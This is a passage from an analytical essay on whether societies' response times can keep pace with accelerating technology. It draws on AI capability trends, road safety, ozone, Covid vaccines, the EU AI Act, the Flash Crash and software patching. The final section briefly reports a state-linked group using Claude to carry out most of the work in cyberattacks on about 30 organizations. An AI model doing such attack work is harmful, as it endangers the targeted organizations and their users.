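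This is better evidence than Crawford's four adoption times, which each measured something different, but it still doesn't measure windows. The lag runs from a technology's invention to its adoption in a particular country, and a country that adopts late can learn from the mistakes of earlier adopters. As lags shrink, it loses some of that warning. But vaccines, filters and safety devices are technologies too, so they may also arrive sooner. The decline is also limited because a lag can't fall below zero. Going from 80 years to 40 removes much more warning than going from four years to two.

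### Artificial intelligence

AI provides the strongest recent evidence of growth whose percentage rate is itself rising. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of tasks that a system completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

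In March 2026 METR corrected those figures, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time at a little over four months, using tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026, so the series can't show whether the pace has risen since.

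Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many AI tests into a single index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. From then through September 2026, it rose steadily by 14 or 15 points a year. That resembles one of Philippon's bends more than continuing acceleration, although nobody knows how many points on such an index would matter to a society.

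AI is also a single technology, and these curves may flatten as they did for Crawford's Macs. But unlike other technologies, AI could supply the missing researchers. Kremer's feedback loop broke when greater wealth stopped leading to more people, and machines that do research would replace that link. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet self-sustaining. The companies' pauses in training that year make the trend harder to interpret.

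### Why change might be bounded

Physics sets some limits regardless of what people invent. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 from the Sun. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) gives a rough doubling time of 35 years for both the world economy and energy use. At that rate, energy use would match the absorbed sunlight in about 440 years. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If that energy came from fuel or nuclear fusion, the Earth would by then be roughly 50°C hotter, without counting the effect of greenhouse gases.

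Technology can improve without using more energy, as computers have, so a limit on energy isn't directly a limit on invention. The speed of light limits how fast any system can coordinate over a distance, since a signal needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway around the Earth. That delay is too short to matter to a legislature. If the time available to respond shrank to this limit, almost every human response would already be too late.

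The time experiments take sets a more practical limit. To find out whether an artificial hip lasts twenty years, surgeons may have to wait twenty years, unless a faster test is good enough. Inventors also face delays, as Ord's generation time showed, and these should eventually stop response windows from shrinking. But people who care about side effects have to wait the longest. Developers of a vaccine for healthy people have to look for rare or delayed injuries, while someone releasing a harmful virus doesn't need a five-year safety trial.

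There may also be a limited number of things to discover. Researchers can discover electricity only once, and the results of Bloom and colleagues are what one would expect if researchers find the easy things first. However, existing technologies can also be combined, and just thirty of them form more than a billion possible combinations. Most are surely useless, but no one knows how many are useful, so this reason to expect a limit is the hardest to assess.

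Crawford's "perception of adequacy" is an economic reason to expect limits, since people stop paying for improvements they don't need. This reasoning works for paper clips and hamburgers but badly for weapons, because whether a weapon is adequate depends on what the enemy has.

So growth probably has a ceiling, and output won't become infinite in 2047. But growth may destroy a society before reaching that ceiling. In the energy example, waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 1°C some two centuries before energy use matched incoming sunlight. Naudé compares economic growth to a tumour and expects it to end when the burden becomes lethal. He estimates that growth will reach the thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence, if anyone builds one.

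Roodman ran a simulation in which nature slowly replenishes resources and economic activity uses them up. As output takes off, resources collapse and output falls to zero. Growth in the simulation is bounded, but the society is still ruined. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly because real people, unlike the simulated ones, would notice the shortage and change what they do.

Also, bounded technological change only stops the time available to respond from getting shorter. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and it still would if nobody ever invented anything again.

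## Historical data on how long societies take to respond

Shrinking windows matter less if delays shrink with them. To find out where the time in a slow response goes, it helps to divide the response delay into five parts:

- Detection: someone notices that something is wrong.
- Diagnosis: researchers find the cause and a remedy.
- Decision: the people with the power to act agree to do so.
- Deployment: companies and governments build, distribute or enforce the remedy.
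- Change of behaviour: people actually use it.

Suppose a town's well makes people ill. A doctor notices the cases, a laboratory finds bacteria in the water, the council votes for a new well, workers dig it, and the townspeople stop drinking from the old one. A better laboratory speeds up only the diagnosis. These steps can overlap or come in a different order, so their durations don't always add up to the total delay.

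### Road deaths in the United States

Crawford's main example of a slow response is the car. In Erasmatazz's *Necessity of Adaptation*, he says the United States took roughly 60 years to bring deaths per mile driven down to a stable level. The yearly figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) show no stable level after 60 years. The rate peaked at 45.3 deaths per 100 million miles in 1909, then fell to 24.1 in 1921 and 3.2 in 1981. Crawford's 60 years may run from 1921 to 1981, but the rate fell by another two-thirds after that, to 1.08 in 2014. It rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to 1.19 in 2024.

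For the first half of 2026, the estimate in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* is 1.02. (NHTSA is the federal road safety regulator. The first half of a year usually looks better than the whole. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the year.)

How long the response took depends on what counts as adequate. From its peak in 1909, the death rate took 13 years to halve and 63 years to fall by 90%, which is close to Crawford's figure. But the number of people killed each year kept rising until 1972, when it reached 55,600, and it was still 39,254 in 2024.

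Detection took no time, since anyone can see a car crash. Diagnosis took much longer, because for decades officials mostly blamed drivers. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the cars as well, and ABC 17 News credits it with prompting the laws that created the first federal safety agencies. The decision then came quickly, and by 1968 the federal government required seat belts in new cars. But no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984.

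Car safety systems spread slowly because a new standard covers only new cars, and the old ones have to wear out. Consumer Reports estimates, according to Automotive Fleet, that four systems already on the market, including automatic emergency braking, would prevent about 11,800 deaths a year if every vehicle had them. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that NHTSA has given manufacturers two more years to fit automatic braking to all new light vehicles.

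Crawford blames most of the remaining deaths on "stupid behavior", and attributes a third to drunk driving and a quarter to speeding. In the official figures for 2024, 30% of deaths involved a drunk driver and 29% involved speeding. But much of the improvement didn't require people to behave better. NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 was 56% less likely to kill its occupants than the average vehicle of the late 1950s. Safer vehicles alone would have cut the death rate from about 5.2 to 2.3. It fell to 1.14, so everything else, such as better roads and emergency medicine, roughly halved it again.

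The yearly figures also show that deaths started to fall because driving was growing more slowly. The death rate per mile fell by an average of 3.3% a year both between 1921 and 1972 and between 1972 and 2014. Deaths rose in the first period because the distance Americans drove was growing by about 6% a year, and fell in the second because it was growing by only 2%. Since society didn't get faster at making roads safe, the fall in deaths is evidence for bounded change rather than adaptive speed-up.

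The laws may still have helped, because engineers had presumably made the cheapest improvements by the 1970s and progress might have slowed without new rules. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019.

### The ozone layer

Scientists worked out how the ozone layer could be damaged before anyone had measured any damage. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a calculation about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. They argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that would destroy the ozone shielding the Earth from ultraviolet light.

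The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later. They signed it 13 years after scientists first proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone, and a little over two years after the ozone hole was reported.

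The original treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing nearly all of them by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. Deployment therefore took nine years in rich countries and 23 in poorer ones. Consumers hardly had to change their behaviour, because a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold.

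Even a complete response took time to work, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

The response came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, but in time to prevent much greater ozone loss. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and found that two-thirds of the planet's ozone would be gone by 2065.

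### Warming after emissions stop

Crawford believes the climate has a similar lag because the oceans delay the full effect of carbon emissions by roughly 30 years. He says the planet would keep warming for about that long even if all emissions stopped today. Climate scientists no longer expect such continued warming after carbon dioxide emissions stop.

The older idea assumes that the concentration of carbon dioxide stays constant. Temperatures would then keep rising for decades, because the oceans take a long time to warm up. But the concentration stays constant only if people keep emitting. If emissions stop, oceans and plants go on absorbing carbon dioxide and the concentration falls. This has a cooling effect that roughly cancels the warming that the oceans have delayed.

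Andrew MacDougall and colleagues (2020) compared 18 climate models in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* Fifty years after carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the simulated global temperature was on average 0.07°C lower than when emissions stopped. Results from individual models ranged from 0.36°C cooler to 0.29°C warmer, so some further warming is possible, but the best estimate is close to none. If emissions of other pollutants stopped too, the decline in methane would cool the planet, while the loss of particles that reflect sunlight would warm it. Even without further warming, the temperature would not return to its old level, and the sea would continue to rise for centuries.

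The correction shortens Crawford's estimate of the delay by three decades. Most of the delay comes from the time people take to decide on and deploy a response, which they can control, rather than from the oceans. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024.

### Covid-19 vaccines

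The fastest large response on record is probably the development of vaccines against Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. The previous fastest vaccine, developed for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

Moderna settled on the design of its own vaccine within days of seeing the sequence and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. It could move fast because researchers had already spent years studying the mRNA method and the proteins of related coronaviruses, so part of the response was anticipatory. Testing whether the vaccines were safe and effective took most of the 326 days.

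Deploying the vaccines took longer than developing them. About half the world's people had received at least one dose by November 2021, 22 months after the virus's genome sequence was published, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had by the end of that year. Some people who could get a vaccine refused it. Crawford writes in Erasmatazz's *Refutatio* that developing and deploying the vaccines took over a year, which understates the delay.

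The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, which the response came too late to prevent. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines came in time to prevent 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in the first year of vaccination.

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The plan is to develop prototype vaccines in advance for each dangerous family of viruses and to keep trial networks and factories ready.

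By the end of 2025 nobody had done this for a new pathogen. The most encouraging result came from Uganda, which began a vaccine trial in February 2025, four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. But the researchers already had a candidate vaccine, and the vaccine was only entering a trial, not being authorized for use.

Governments also have to pay for this readiness between pandemics. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Crawford predicted that systems would lose capacity they don't currently need, although here a political decision caused the loss rather than a leaner competitor.

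A vaccine trial can also go only so fast, because it includes waits that faster computers don't shorten. Pfizer started measuring protection a week after the second dose, four weeks after the first, and then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI mainly by its purpose, such as screening job applicants, but a chatbot that can write poems or computer code has no single purpose. So lawmakers had to work out rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They reached agreement in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release.

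Most of its duties were to start later. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed in August. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices in August 2027. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these deadlines, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The first high-risk duties will therefore apply five years after ChatGPT's release, 16 months later than planned. (Kim's simulation of the Act used the original timetable.)

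If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles about every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, the sixteen-month postponement allows almost four more doublings. The danger doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate, because a hiring system can be unfair without being very capable. The five years cover only the time until the rules apply. The true response delay could be longer, because nobody knows yet whether the rules will prevent the harms they address.

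### Whether delays are getting shorter

The table compares how long the parts took in each case.

| | US road deaths | Ozone layer | Covid-19 vaccines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and diagnosis | More than 50 years | Cause proposed in 1974, damage measured in 1985 | 11 months from sequence to proven vaccine | Still incomplete |
| Decision | About three years after Nader's book | 13 years after the hypothesis | Three weeks after Pfizer's US application | 39 months from proposal to law |
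| Deployment | Still under way | 9 to 23 years | 11 months to reach half the world | Up to four years |
| Change of behaviour | 16 years from belts in cars to the first law on wearing them | Hardly needed | Incomplete, because some people refused | Unknown |

The threats in these cases are too different to establish a trend, so it is better to compare similar ones. After the influenza pandemic of 1918, scientists took 15 years to isolate a human influenza virus. They identified the virus that causes AIDS about two years after the first reports of the disease in 1981. In 2003 they sequenced the SARS virus about a month after the global alert, and in 2020 the sequence of the Covid-19 virus appeared 11 days after China reported the first cluster of cases. Identifying the cause of an epidemic has become much faster, but a remedy doesn't always follow. There is still no vaccine against HIV.

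Decisions show much less improvement. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a fair comparison for the AI Act. It took 52 months from proposal to entry into force, and companies then had two years to prepare, for a total of 76 months. The AI Act entered into force after only 39 months, but its first high-risk duties will apply 79 months after the proposal, so slower deployment offset the faster decision. Two laws are weak evidence, but they show why measuring only one part of a delay is misleading.

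Deployment can slow as products improve. The average American car is now nearly 13 years old, compared with about eight and a half in the mid-1990s, because cars last longer. A new safety device therefore takes longer to reach most of the cars on the road, unless manufacturers can add it through a software update.

The European Environment Agency published more than thirty case studies in the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm done by asbestos dust. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931, and the EU didn't agree on a full ban until 1999. In 1969 a British committee warned that feeding antibiotics to healthy farm animals could breed resistant bacteria, and the EU ended their use to promote growth in 2006. In many of the cases someone detected the problem early, and most of the delay came between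 the warning and the decision to act.

The agency chose cases that offered lessons about late action, so quick responses were unlikely to be included, and the average delay can't be used to estimate how long societies usually take to respond. The sample can also make delays appear to be falling when they aren't. By the time the first volume appeared, a warning from 1898 could have gone unheeded for a century, but a warning from 1980 could have gone unheeded for at most 21 years. The more recent delays in the book would therefore tend to be shorter even if delays had never changed.

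Acting early has a downside if the warning is wrong. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of reacting to a false alarm, and judged that only four of the alarms were false. This is evidence that societies err more often by waiting, though the count depends on how strictly one defines a false alarm.

### Knowing too late to act

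Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Legal scholars call the resulting gap the *pacing problem*. This is essentially Crawford's fixed-rate model applied to law, and the obvious remedy is to make law change faster.

The *Collingridge dilemma* is a harder problem. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

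Asbestos has both problems in an extreme form. The cancers it causes often appear 30 or 40 years after exposure, and by the time they did, builders had put it into millions of homes. If a technology becomes too entrenched to remove cheaply in year 20 and its harm becomes clear only in year 30, even an immediate decision to remove it comes ten years too late.

Collingridge's advice was to introduce technologies in small steps, keep them flexible and learn from mistakes while they are still easy to correct. This gives a society more time to respond but does not make it respond faster. Another option is to predict the harm, as Molina and Rowland did for CFCs. The Rio Declaration of 1992 supports acting on such predictions, since it states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Critics of stricter versions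 of this principle, which ban a product until its maker proves it safe, argue that such rules would block almost anything new.

### Whether societies have to wait for a new generation

If people run the world on what they learned before 40, as Crawford suggests, societies must change mainly by *generational replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Surveys that follow the same generation, or the same individuals, over many years can distinguish this from people changing their minds.

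Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) analyzed answers to 183 survey questions from people interviewed three times over four years. People who changed their answers usually went back to their earlier ones, which supports Crawford. But lasting changes were more common on prominent public issues, which matter most for responding to a threat. Dawn Baunach (2012) studied American attitudes to same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 and attributed about two-thirds of the change to people changing their minds and the rest to generational replacement.

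Behaviour can change faster still. In the early 1980s about one American in seven wore a seat belt, and by 1994 more than half did. If adult life lasts from 18 to 80, about a sixth of adults die and are replaced by younger ones every ten years. Generational replacement could therefore account for less than half of the increase, even if every new adult wore a belt and nobody who died had. Most of the increase must have come from people who had driven without belts for years and then started wearing them, largely because new laws required it.

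Evidence is mixed on whether science changes through generational replacement, as the physicist Max Planck suggested when he remarked that new truths win because their opponents die. David Hull and colleagues (1978) found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found some support for Planck's remark. After a leading life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with that person published about 8% more in the same field.

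(Crawford's Civil War generals are a poor example of his own mechanism. Ulysses Grant was 38 when the war began. George McClellan was 34 and had been running a railway.)

A 40-year lag is therefore plausible for private attitudes that nobody challenges, but it isn't the minimum time a society needs to respond, because laws and public arguments can change people's behavior in much less than a generation.

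### When only some things speed up

This history gives mixed support to adaptive speed-up. Technology has greatly shortened some parts of the delay, especially diagnosis, but has done little to shorten others. The main reply to the objection is that this unevenness will matter more as technology accelerates.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine the scientific and technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. They think AI that can replace human researchers will probably cause a similar compression. People would be less prepared for the changes because they can't think or learn ten times faster, and elections and official consultations have fixed schedules. If every historical process sped up tenfold, including thought and politics, nobody would be worse prepared.

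If events sped up tenfold, living through a century of them would be like living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

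Some arithmetic shows how quickly the human part comes to dominate. Let D be the delay today and h the share of it that runs at human speed. If everything else becomes s times as fast, the delay falls to

D(h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never be less than hD. Suppose a response takes ten years, six of them for argument, legislation and training, and the window is 50 years. If technology accelerates tenfold, the window shrinks to five years, while the delay falls only to 6.4, so the response is late. In this example responses become late once the acceleration is more than about 7.7-fold. If only one of the ten years runs at human speed, that limit rises to 41-fold. It therefore pays to shorten the human part before the acceleration begins.

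The American authorization of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine is a small example. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give 15 days' public notice. The notice period can't explain the whole month, since Pfizer didn't apply for authorization until 11 days after its first announcement. The 15 days were a small part of a development time of nearly a year, but if everything else had gone ten times as fast, they would have been a third of a process lasting about 46 days.

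Research would also accelerate unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Slow or expensive experiments would delay some dangerous technologies, but they would also delay treatments for a virus that someone had designed on a computer.

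The human part isn't completely fixed, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could speed up deliberation by checking claims and arguments as people make them, forecasting the effects of a policy, and helping officials draft better rules. It could also negotiate. Two rivals might each give confidential information to AI delegates, which would work out a deal, report only the terms and erase everything else. Such delegates might settle in hours what now takes diplomats months, but governments would still have to trust the result enough to sign it.

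There is some experimental evidence that AI can help people change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. They also warn that the same abilities could be used for propaganda, or could make people so suspicious of clever arguments that they ignore good advice. Either outcome would lengthen the decision stage.

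Much also depends on whether officials can use these tools. Civil servants who handle sensitive matters often can't use the best AI systems available to the public, and those who can may not trust them. Building trust and changing the rules takes years, so MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting now. They also suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of very rapid AI progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Governments could then have a response ready instead of spending the first months arguing about whether anything unusual is happening.

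### Defences that don't depend on the threat

A deliberate attacker seems to be the worst case for any delayed response. Crawford's terrorists, with their series of new viruses, do stay ahead of the defence if every defence has to start by identifying the particular virus, as vaccines do.

Some defences can be prepared before anyone has identified the virus. A well-fitting respirator filters an airborne virus whatever its genetic sequence, and so does a good ventilation system. If hospitals and power stations stock respirators, their workers can put them on within minutes of an alarm, whereas even the 100 Days Mission would leave them without a vaccine for more than three months. Monitoring sewage for any genetic sequence that is becoming more common unusually fast could also raise the alarm earlier. Defenders would complete most of the response in advance, so attackers would have to find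 a way around it.

A defence that is useful every day is less open to the usual objection that nobody will pay for protection against an attack that may never come. Cleaner indoor air would reduce ordinary colds and influenza, so a building owner could have a reason to pay for it even if no terrorist ever releases anything. Crawford's argument that competition removes idle capacity doesn't apply to defences in everyday use.

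Jersey City began chlorinating its drinking water in 1908, and other American cities soon followed. Chlorine kills most dangerous bacteria, including ones nobody has identified, so a city doesn't have to diagnose each new one to make its water safe. But *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite with a tough shell, survives normal chlorination. In 1993 it got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee and made an estimated 400,000 people ill. That was an accident, but an attacker would search for such a gap, and once one was found, defenders would have to start again with diagnosis.

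## Markets and computer networks that move faster than people

Harm in financial markets and computer networks can be over before anyone knows it has begun, whereas a contaminated water supply makes people ill over days or weeks. If late responses always led to collapse, markets and networks should have collapsed many times by now.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts the sequence of events from the official investigation.

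At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund used a program set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. An earlier sale of this size, made partly by hand, had taken the fund about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

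High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon passed them back and forth. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In the worst 15 seconds, the fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200 of them, while the price fell by 1.7%. At that rate, the price would have fallen by almost 7% in the minute a supervisor might need to notice and stop the trading.

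At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the regulators also concluded that the pause had helped.

Individual shares then fared worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after large price moves so that staff could check whether the data were right. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they left the market without buyers. Some firms switched to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Some shares sold for a penny, and according to the official report by the SEC, the American stock market regulator, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than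 60% away from their values moments before.

By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the indexes closed about 3% down. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled only the 20,000 trades that were more than 60% off the earlier price, so someone who had sold at 55% below it got nothing back.

The investigation took people months. The preliminary findings came after 12 days, the final findings after 147 days and the recommendations after 288 days, according to the dates in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, which regulates futures.

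### Deciding before the event

The five-second pause was fast because nobody had to decide on it that afternoon. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of how faster computing affects society, gives a more familiar example. Within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, an airbag's control unit determines whether to fire the airbag. The engineers could take years to choose the conditions for firing, and the driver doesn't have to decide anything.

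A rule set in advance moves the slow part of the response, studying the danger and arguing about what to do, to before the event. Only detection and execution remain, and machines can do both. This anticipatory response depends on someone having foreseen roughly what would happen.

Regulators added more such rules after the crash. From 10 June 2010, five weeks later, trading in any S&P 500 company's shares stopped for five minutes if their price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. SIFMA (2020), which represents American securities firms, lists two later reforms. Regulators banned the token quotes, such as a penny a share, that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them, and they set a price band for each share and blocked trades outside it.

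The Flash Crash didn't trigger any of the existing market-wide *circuit breakers*, which stop all trading after a large fall. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020) recounts how the exchanges later lowered the thresholds and tied them to the S&P 500. The thresholds are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close, as Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* explains.

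The 7% breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to Covid-19. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that people traded more and bought the shares that had fallen furthest. It concludes that, overall, the halts helped to stabilize the market.

A common worry is the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt. The WFE, the exchanges' own trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy is more sceptical, since prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But that may happen in any panic, and the center also quotes the New York Stock Exchange's report that the market steadied near the 7% level on three of the four days. Four halts in one crisis are too few to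 show whether expecting a halt makes traders rush to sell.

Badly chosen rules for halting trading can make markets less stable. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide circuit breakers, with a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. Because the two levels were so close, traders who feared being locked in had good reason to sell before the market reached the second. The breakers closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended them the next day. In the United States, the rules for individual securities produced almost 1,300 halts on 24 August 2015, mostly in funds that hold many shares. When some of those shares aren't trading, traders can't tell exactly what the fund is worth, so halting one security can disrupt trading in another.

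Sandberg explains that such rules are hard to write because a breaker needs a measurement that crosses the threshold whenever trading should stop and at no other time. A measurement that misses some dangers gives people a false sense of security, and one that crosses the threshold too easily causes false alarms.

### Price jumps too short to notice

Most sudden price moves are far too small to trigger a circuit breaker. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for jumps and drops of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and consisted of at least ten consecutive moves in the same direction. They found 18,520, more than ten per trading day. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate.

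The statistics of these events changed as their duration dropped below about one second. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), the later version of the study, interprets this as a transition to a market where only machines interact, because people can no longer intervene in time.

Their model offers an explanation. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from. If programs look only at whether the last three price moves were up or down, the model has 16 distinct strategies. A hundred traders must share them, and those who share one all buy or sell at the same moment. Quadrupling the number of traders in such a crowded market makes the swings about four times as large, whereas they would only double if there were more strategies than traders.

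But later work suggests that the main cause is single orders moving the price, rather than machines reacting to each other. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60% of events, a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change. Fewer than 40% of the prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 among a similar set in 2021, though 492 of the 2021 events occurred on one day of frantic trading. It attributes most events to moments when few offers are available, so that one order can move the price a long way, whoever places it.

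Johnson and colleagues also suggest that the small jumps may resemble the tiny cracks that appear in an aircraft before it breaks, since the ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions and the jumps occurred in the same years as a financial crisis. But the crisis may instead have caused jumps, because Braun and colleagues found that large orders, and therefore jumps, become more common during a crisis. Either way, people could not respond to any of these thousands of events as they happened, and the market kept working.

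### Software flaws and patches

On 25 January 2003 a program called Slammer began spreading between computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues calculated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the program reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Cash machines stopped working and airlines cancelled flights. Nobody could have designed and installed a remedy in ten minutes, but Microsoft had released a *patch*, a correction to the software, six months earlier, and it protected everyone who had installed it.

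For most flaws, the race between attackers and defenders lasts days or weeks. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes.

| Period | First known attack, on average |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days after the patch |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days after |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days after |
| 2023 | 5 days after |
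| 2025 | about 7 days before |

The last figure, from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, is negative because attackers often use a flaw before the software's maker has produced a patch. Installing patches faster cannot prevent those attacks. A few extreme cases can also change the average substantially. Mandiant left out 15 flaws as outliers in 2023, and including them would have raised the figure from 5 days to 47.

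Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* measures how long organizations take to patch flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as already in use by attackers. The 2024 edition found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of them. According to the 2026 edition, organizations completely fixed only 26% of such flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. That median can only cover flaws that organizations did fix, so it isn't comparable with the 55 days.

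Subtracting Mandiant's figures from Verizon's doesn't show how late a typical organization is. Mandiant records the first attack on anyone, whereas Verizon records how long many organizations stay exposed. A company that installs a patch after 43 days may be weeks behind the first attack without ever having been a target. Both series also leave out the large majority of flaws, which attackers never use. Still, attacks have been starting earlier while patching hasn't sped up similarly, which is what Crawford's argument predicts.

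AI is shortening some of the steps for both attackers and defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Also in 2025, the American research agency DARPA held a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average.

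Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if people can't fix them as fast. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, more than 99% of them were still unpatched. Developers have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else, and then users have to install it. Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access first so they could do some of this work before attackers had similar tools.

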